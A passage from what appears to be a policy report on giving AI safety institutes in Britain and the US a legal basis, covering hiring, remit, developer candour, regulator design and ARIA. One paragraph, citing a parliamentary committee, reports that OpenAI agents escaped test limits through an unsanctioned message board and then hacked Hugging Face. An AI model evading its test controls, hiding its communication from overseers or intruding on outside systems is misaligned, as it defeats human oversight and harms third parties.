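Replacing such people is slow, partly because new staff may need security clearance before they can see sensitive results. While candidates wait, developers may release several new models that the institute cannot test properly. Researchers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may also doubt that a government post is worth a large pay cut.

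A government can build a small team quickly if it wants to. The British Taskforce recruited its first team within weeks in 2023, but a weakened institute could not count on the same money or backing from a Prime Minister. If its statute survived, a later government could at least start recruiting without passing a new founding act. Congress has been able to revive the Office of Technology Assessment in this way since 1995, but it rebuilt the expertise elsewhere.

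## What a statute costs in speed and flexibility

A founding statute can make a public body harder to close, but it can also slow the body down. AI safety institutes compete for researchers with companies that can hire in a week, and they rewrite their tests for each generation of models. They also rely on developers to show them unreleased systems. A badly drafted law could make it harder to recruit, update tests and get access to these systems, though a good one could give the institutes more freedom than they have now.

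### Hiring specialists quickly

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can make exceptions under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 if the needs of the service justify them.

The institute approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the people the institute wanted to hire normally go from application to first day within a week. The institute's department argued that the team had an urgent goal and that nobody else in government had the skills. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let the institute hire several people for a type of role without seeking permission for each one. In return, the institute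 had to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report its appointments. The Commission later raised the department's allowance and extended the method to other organisations.

These appointments don't last long. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people, in reports dated April to October 2025, who joined the institute at the grade or salary of a civil service director. They included research engineers, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. All 15 had temporary posts approved for 24 months, so the approvals start to run out in 2027. A department needs the Commission's consent to extend any appointment at that level, according to the same document.

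Pay is still a problem. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500. The department's director general for AI, a more senior post, could earn up to £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Paying a research engineer a director's salary is a large concession by civil service standards, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) noted that the institute still pays less than the private sector.

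The exceptions are also politically vulnerable. They accounted for 4,498 of the 60,544 civil service appointments in 2024–25, or about 7%, according to the Civil Service Commission. In August 2024 the Commission (2024) wrote to heads of departments about public interest in several recent appointments by exception, and then reviewed the ones that departments had approved themselves. The science department, DSIT, explained in its *Response* to questions about its own appointments that many were short-term technical staff for the institute. The Commission was largely satisfied with departments' procedures. But it could tighten its approvals for everyone after a scandal about appointments elsewhere, and the institute has no law of its own to rely on.

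A statute would not necessarily slow hiring. A statutory institute within the civil service would face the same competition rules and need the same exceptions. Parliament could instead set it up outside the civil service, as it did with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets ARIA appoint its own employees and borrow staff from other organisations. ARIA needs a minister's consent for its employees' pay, but it does not need the Civil Service Commission's permission to hire someone without a competition or keep them for a third year.

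In the United States, statute has made hiring more rigid. The law lets NIST make only 15 special appointments of technical experts, a limit that no regulator can raise, and the power to make them ends in 2027. The British institute reported the same number of senior appointments in about seven months, and its regulator could expand the scheme without a vote in Parliament. The comparison is imperfect, because NIST also recruits through ordinary federal jobs and guest research posts.

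Congress can loosen such rules, and the bills to codify the institute would have done so to varying degrees. H.R. 9363 would still cap the institute's special appointments at 15. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* called for a permanent law and for "well-compensated, nonpartisan technical experts". A law could help by granting the power to hire and pay such experts and requiring a yearly report on how that power is used. A fixed number of posts would probably be out of date within a few years.

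### Whether the 2024 list of tasks still fits

The 2024 House bill can help test the concern that a law would freeze an institute's priorities. Its sponsors wrote it before the Trump administration gave the American institute a new mission, and almost two years before AI agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems. The table compares the version Congress printed in September 2024 with work that one or both institutes were doing in 2026, and with the investigation of incidents.

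| Task in 2026 | Relevant wording in the House bill | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for help with cyberattacks and weapons | Evaluations of AI's "capabilities and limitations"; research on misuse | Yes |
| Testing autonomous agents | The same, plus red-teaming for "undesirable system behaviors" | Yes |
| Assessing Chinese models | Evaluations of AI from any country; study of threats to national and economic security | Yes |
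| Research on loss of human control | Research on safety risks "across several timescales" | Yes |
| Advising agencies on the AI they buy | Support for federal agencies' management of AI risks | Yes |
| Investigating incidents | Research on risks, but no duty on companies to supply data | Partly |
| Opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies | Work with allies and international standards bodies | Partly |
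| Checking a company's fixes before officials lift restrictions on its model | Evaluations, but regulators may not use the company's information against it | Testing only |

Most of the work fits because the sponsors described what the centre should measure rather than listing particular products or threats. The bill did not use the word "agent" in the sense of an AI system that acts on its own, but an agent is still an AI system with capabilities and limitations. The bill also said the centre's work "may include" the activities it named, so a director could have added others.

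The bill would have covered even the work on China. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites a House committee's view that the institute should help the country prepare for national security risks from Chinese AI. The bill already directed NIST to assess how people might use AI to create such risks. The Federation also wants the institute to coordinate the response to AI emergencies, but the bill has no provision for that.

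In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). To investigate, an institute would want the agents' logs, the exact version of the model and the engineers' accounts. The House bill would have let the centre study the incident, but expressly did not require companies to share data. An institute without a statute can't require it either, so the obstacle was not an outdated list of tasks in the bill.

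The bill has held up for two years, partly because it required so little, but two years is a short time. A list of compulsory duties is riskier. The 2024 Senate bill would have required the institute to keep developing tools for labelling AI-generated content even if its few specialists had more urgent work. Any bill that adds required duties faster than funding carries the same risk.

The House bill's most rigid parts were the centre's name, the single year of authorized money and the ban on regulators' use of company information, rather than its list of tasks. The bill also mistakenly refers three times to activities in paragraph 6 that are in paragraph 5. If the bill had become law, Congress would have had to pass another law to correct the error, whereas a department can quickly correct its own terms of reference.

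Even an institute without a statute has limits on its remit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help companies become trusted providers of AI assurance. They acknowledge that this would take it beyond its present role as a security research body and would need "a conscious political decision". Ministers could make that decision without Parliament, as Peter Kyle did when he dropped the institute's work on bias. A statute with a narrow remit would make it slower to add or drop areas of work.

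### Candour and compulsion

Developers may tell a tester more if it can't punish them. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Britain's AI safety institute to have a statutory basis but no regulatory powers, because it thought such powers would threaten the safety institute's position as a trusted technical body. It compared the safety institute to NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which do not regulate and which companies respect for their technical work.

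A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to write one that gets its engineers to help testers. A developer that doesn't fear a penalty might let testers try a model without its safeguards, or have an engineer explain why a test failed. If the findings could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to check every answer.

Companies' public positions fit this argument. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists 11 endorsers of the 2024 House bill, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The bill gave NIST no power over these companies. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal evaluator that could not block a model's release, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out, while a rival framework would have let the evaluator do so. But these positions only show which rules the companies prefer, and are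 weak evidence of how candid they would be with a tester that had legal powers.

The opposite argument is that a company can withdraw anything it gives voluntarily. After the British institute lost access for 17 days in autumn 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that it "can no longer take privileged access for granted". The episode is an imperfect example, because the White House asked for the restriction and a British law might not have overcome it. But it does show that the case for voluntary testing assumes developers are free to cooperate whenever they want to.

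The two arguments can both be right, because access to a model is different from candour about it. Parliament could require developers to submit each frontier model for a fixed testing period and leave deeper access to voluntary agreements. A company that fell into dispute with the institute would still have to submit its models for testing. But companies might start to treat this legal minimum as all they had to provide.

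The Tony Blair Institute warned that if Britain compelled developers to give too much access, other countries might copy it in ways that endangered companies' trade secrets. It suggested that Britain need not repeat safety tests done in another country that had signed the declarations from the 2023 and 2024 AI summits. This would save developers time and reduce the number of governments handling their secrets. But Britain would then depend on tests it had not designed, including American reviews that the White House might not let anyone publish.

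### One body or two

The Tony Blair Institute proposed making the AI institute an arm's-length body that would develop tests and publicly report whether companies met their obligations, while existing regulators enforced the rules. A new frontier AI regulator might follow. Until then, ministers could impose penalties based on the institute's evidence, with safeguards to keep politics out of the decisions.

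The paper's model was the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data. The Guardian has statutory independence from the health department but no regulatory powers, which belong to the Information Commissioner. The paper also cited, as a warning, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had meant to make independent but never did. According to the paper, this had made the centre less effective. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though the editors noted that contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

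Oli Ritchie also wants a separate regulator. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain.

The campaign group ControlAI prefers a single body. Under the plan in its paper on a British regulator, the institute would license developers while a new board set the thresholds and a scientific group advised it. In its American brief, ControlAI asks for more independence. It wants Congress to turn the institute into a permanent regulatory agency outside the Commerce Department, whereas the British regulator would stay under the technology department.

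The best reason for a single body is the shortage of experts. Few people can test a frontier model well, and a regulator needs some of them to interpret test results. Two bodies would compete for the same recruits or have to share them. A single body could also act faster in an emergency, because the people who found the danger would work alongside those who could order a model withdrawn.

A single body would also have to judge its own work. If its tests missed a danger, it would have a reason to defend its decision to approve the model. Separate bodies can disagree openly, and a regulator could ask someone else for a second test.

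Separating the institute from the regulator protects companies' candour only if the law also controls what information passes between the two. The Tony Blair Institute's plan is weak here because, if ministers can fine a company on the safety institute's evidence, the company has almost as much reason to be careful with the institute as with a regulator. The House bill's ban on regulatory use goes too far the other way, because a regulator could not act on a company's information even if government scientists had found a danger in it. A better rule might let the institute keep routine findings confidential but require it to report a serious and immediate danger, and let the regulator act on that report. Developers would know in advance which results would reach the regulator, though they might still argue about which dangers were serious and immediate.

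Congress had proposals for both approaches in late 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have put a separate Under Secretary in charge of overseeing AI companies, while the draft SAFE AI Act would give some of the strongest powers to the institute itself.

### The Advanced Research and Invention Agency

ARIA is the clearest British attempt to make a scientific body both durable and quick. The act received royal assent on 24 February 2022, according to its *Explanatory Notes*. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by regulation during its first ten years, which end in 2032. To dissolve it after that, they must consult ARIA and get the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Parliament could still repeal the act sooner.

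The UK Parliament gave ARIA broad functions. ARIA may do, commission or support research in any science, including social science, anywhere in the world, and it can borrow, accept gifts, enter partnerships and form companies. It may also give "particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but has a high risk of failure, which makes it harder for critics to treat every failed project as a misuse of public money.

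The UK Parliament exempted ARIA from two sets of rules that slow public bodies down. A schedule to the ARIA act exempted it from the Public Contracts Regulations, so it could buy equipment and research without the usual public tender. Parliament also left ARIA off the list of bodies covered by the Freedom of Information Act, so it does not have to answer information requests from journalists or the public.

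ARIA's managers have more protection than any of the American bills would have given Collin Burns. The minister chose the first chief executive, but ARIA's chair appoints the others, for terms of up to five years. The minister can veto or remove an executive only on grounds of national security.

An AI institute could not safely copy all of this:

- The minister "may" give ARIA money but does not have to, so ARIA could keep its legal existence for ten years with nothing to spend.
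- The minister can remove the chair on any grounds the minister considers appropriate, and could then choose a more compliant person to appoint the executives.
- The minister can give ARIA binding directions in the interests of national security. Such directions might be rare for a body that funds science, but they could reach almost everything an AI security institute does.
- ARIA must give the minister nearly any information requested, even if it has promised to keep that information confidential. AI developers would want to know this before they shared an unreleased model.

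The freedom from scrutiny also has a drawback. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford. He had taken what she called a global lobbying role with Anthropic but intended to stay at ARIA. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made beforehand and how it would protect commercially valuable information.

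Ministers could have acted, because the act lets them make rules on conflicts of interest and remove the chair. But nobody could use a freedom of information request to make ARIA release its own records on the matter. The head of the National Audit Office still audits ARIA's accounts, ministers must lay its annual report before Parliament, and the parliamentary ombudsman can investigate complaints. These checks often come long after a decision, though. The same conflict would be more serious at an institute that tested Anthropic's models.

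The exemption from procurement rules would probably be more useful to an AI institute than the exemption from information requests. Testers may need extra computing power or an outside specialist within days of receiving a model, and a public tender could take longer than the whole test. A blanket exemption from information requests would reassure developers, but the Freedom of Information Act already lets public bodies withhold trade secrets. Secrecy could also harm an AI institute more than a research funder, because the institute asks the public to trust its judgement.

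An AI act that moved the present institute into such a body would need clauses like those in the ARIA act, which let ministers transfer staff, property and contracts from their department to the new agency. Without them, researchers might have to reapply for their jobs.

### Clauses that let a law change

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The 2024 House bill would have ended after six years, which would have given Congress a reason to check whether the centre was still useful. ARIA's act instead guarantees a minimum life and sets no end date. A sunset clause is attractive for a technology that changes quickly, but it makes it easier for opponents to close an institute without answering for it, because they do not have to vote against it if they can block a vote on renewal. Recruitment could also suffer in the final year or two, when candidates could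 not be sure that the institute would survive.

A broad purpose clause describes what a body is for and leaves its leaders to choose the work. It would let an institute move from chatbots to agents without a new law, as the House bill's wording did. But it weakens accountability, because if a minister or director later drops an awkward subject, Parliament cannot show that the law required the work. Parliament could reduce this problem by also giving the institute a few firm duties, such as testing for loss of control and publishing an annual account of any work it has stopped.

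Powers to amend by regulation let ministers change details without a new bill. The Tony Blair Institute wanted ministers or expert bodies to set most technical details this way, including computing thresholds, testing methods and the terms of access to models. It thought any threshold fixed in an act would soon be out of date, and preferred one that combined several measures, such as computing power and training cost. Using regulations is sensible for a threshold that developers can overtake in a year. It would be much riskier for the AI safety institute's independence or its right to publish, because a minister could then remove protections that Parliament had meant to secure.

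How closely Parliament scrutinises regulations depends on the procedure. Under the ARIA act, both Houses must approve regulations that dissolve the agency, while most other regulations take effect unless either House objects. An AI act could use the stricter procedure for any change that weakened the institute or relaxed developers' duties, and the lighter one for updates to technical definitions. In an emergency, ministers could tighten a threshold immediately and ask Parliament to confirm the change within a few weeks.
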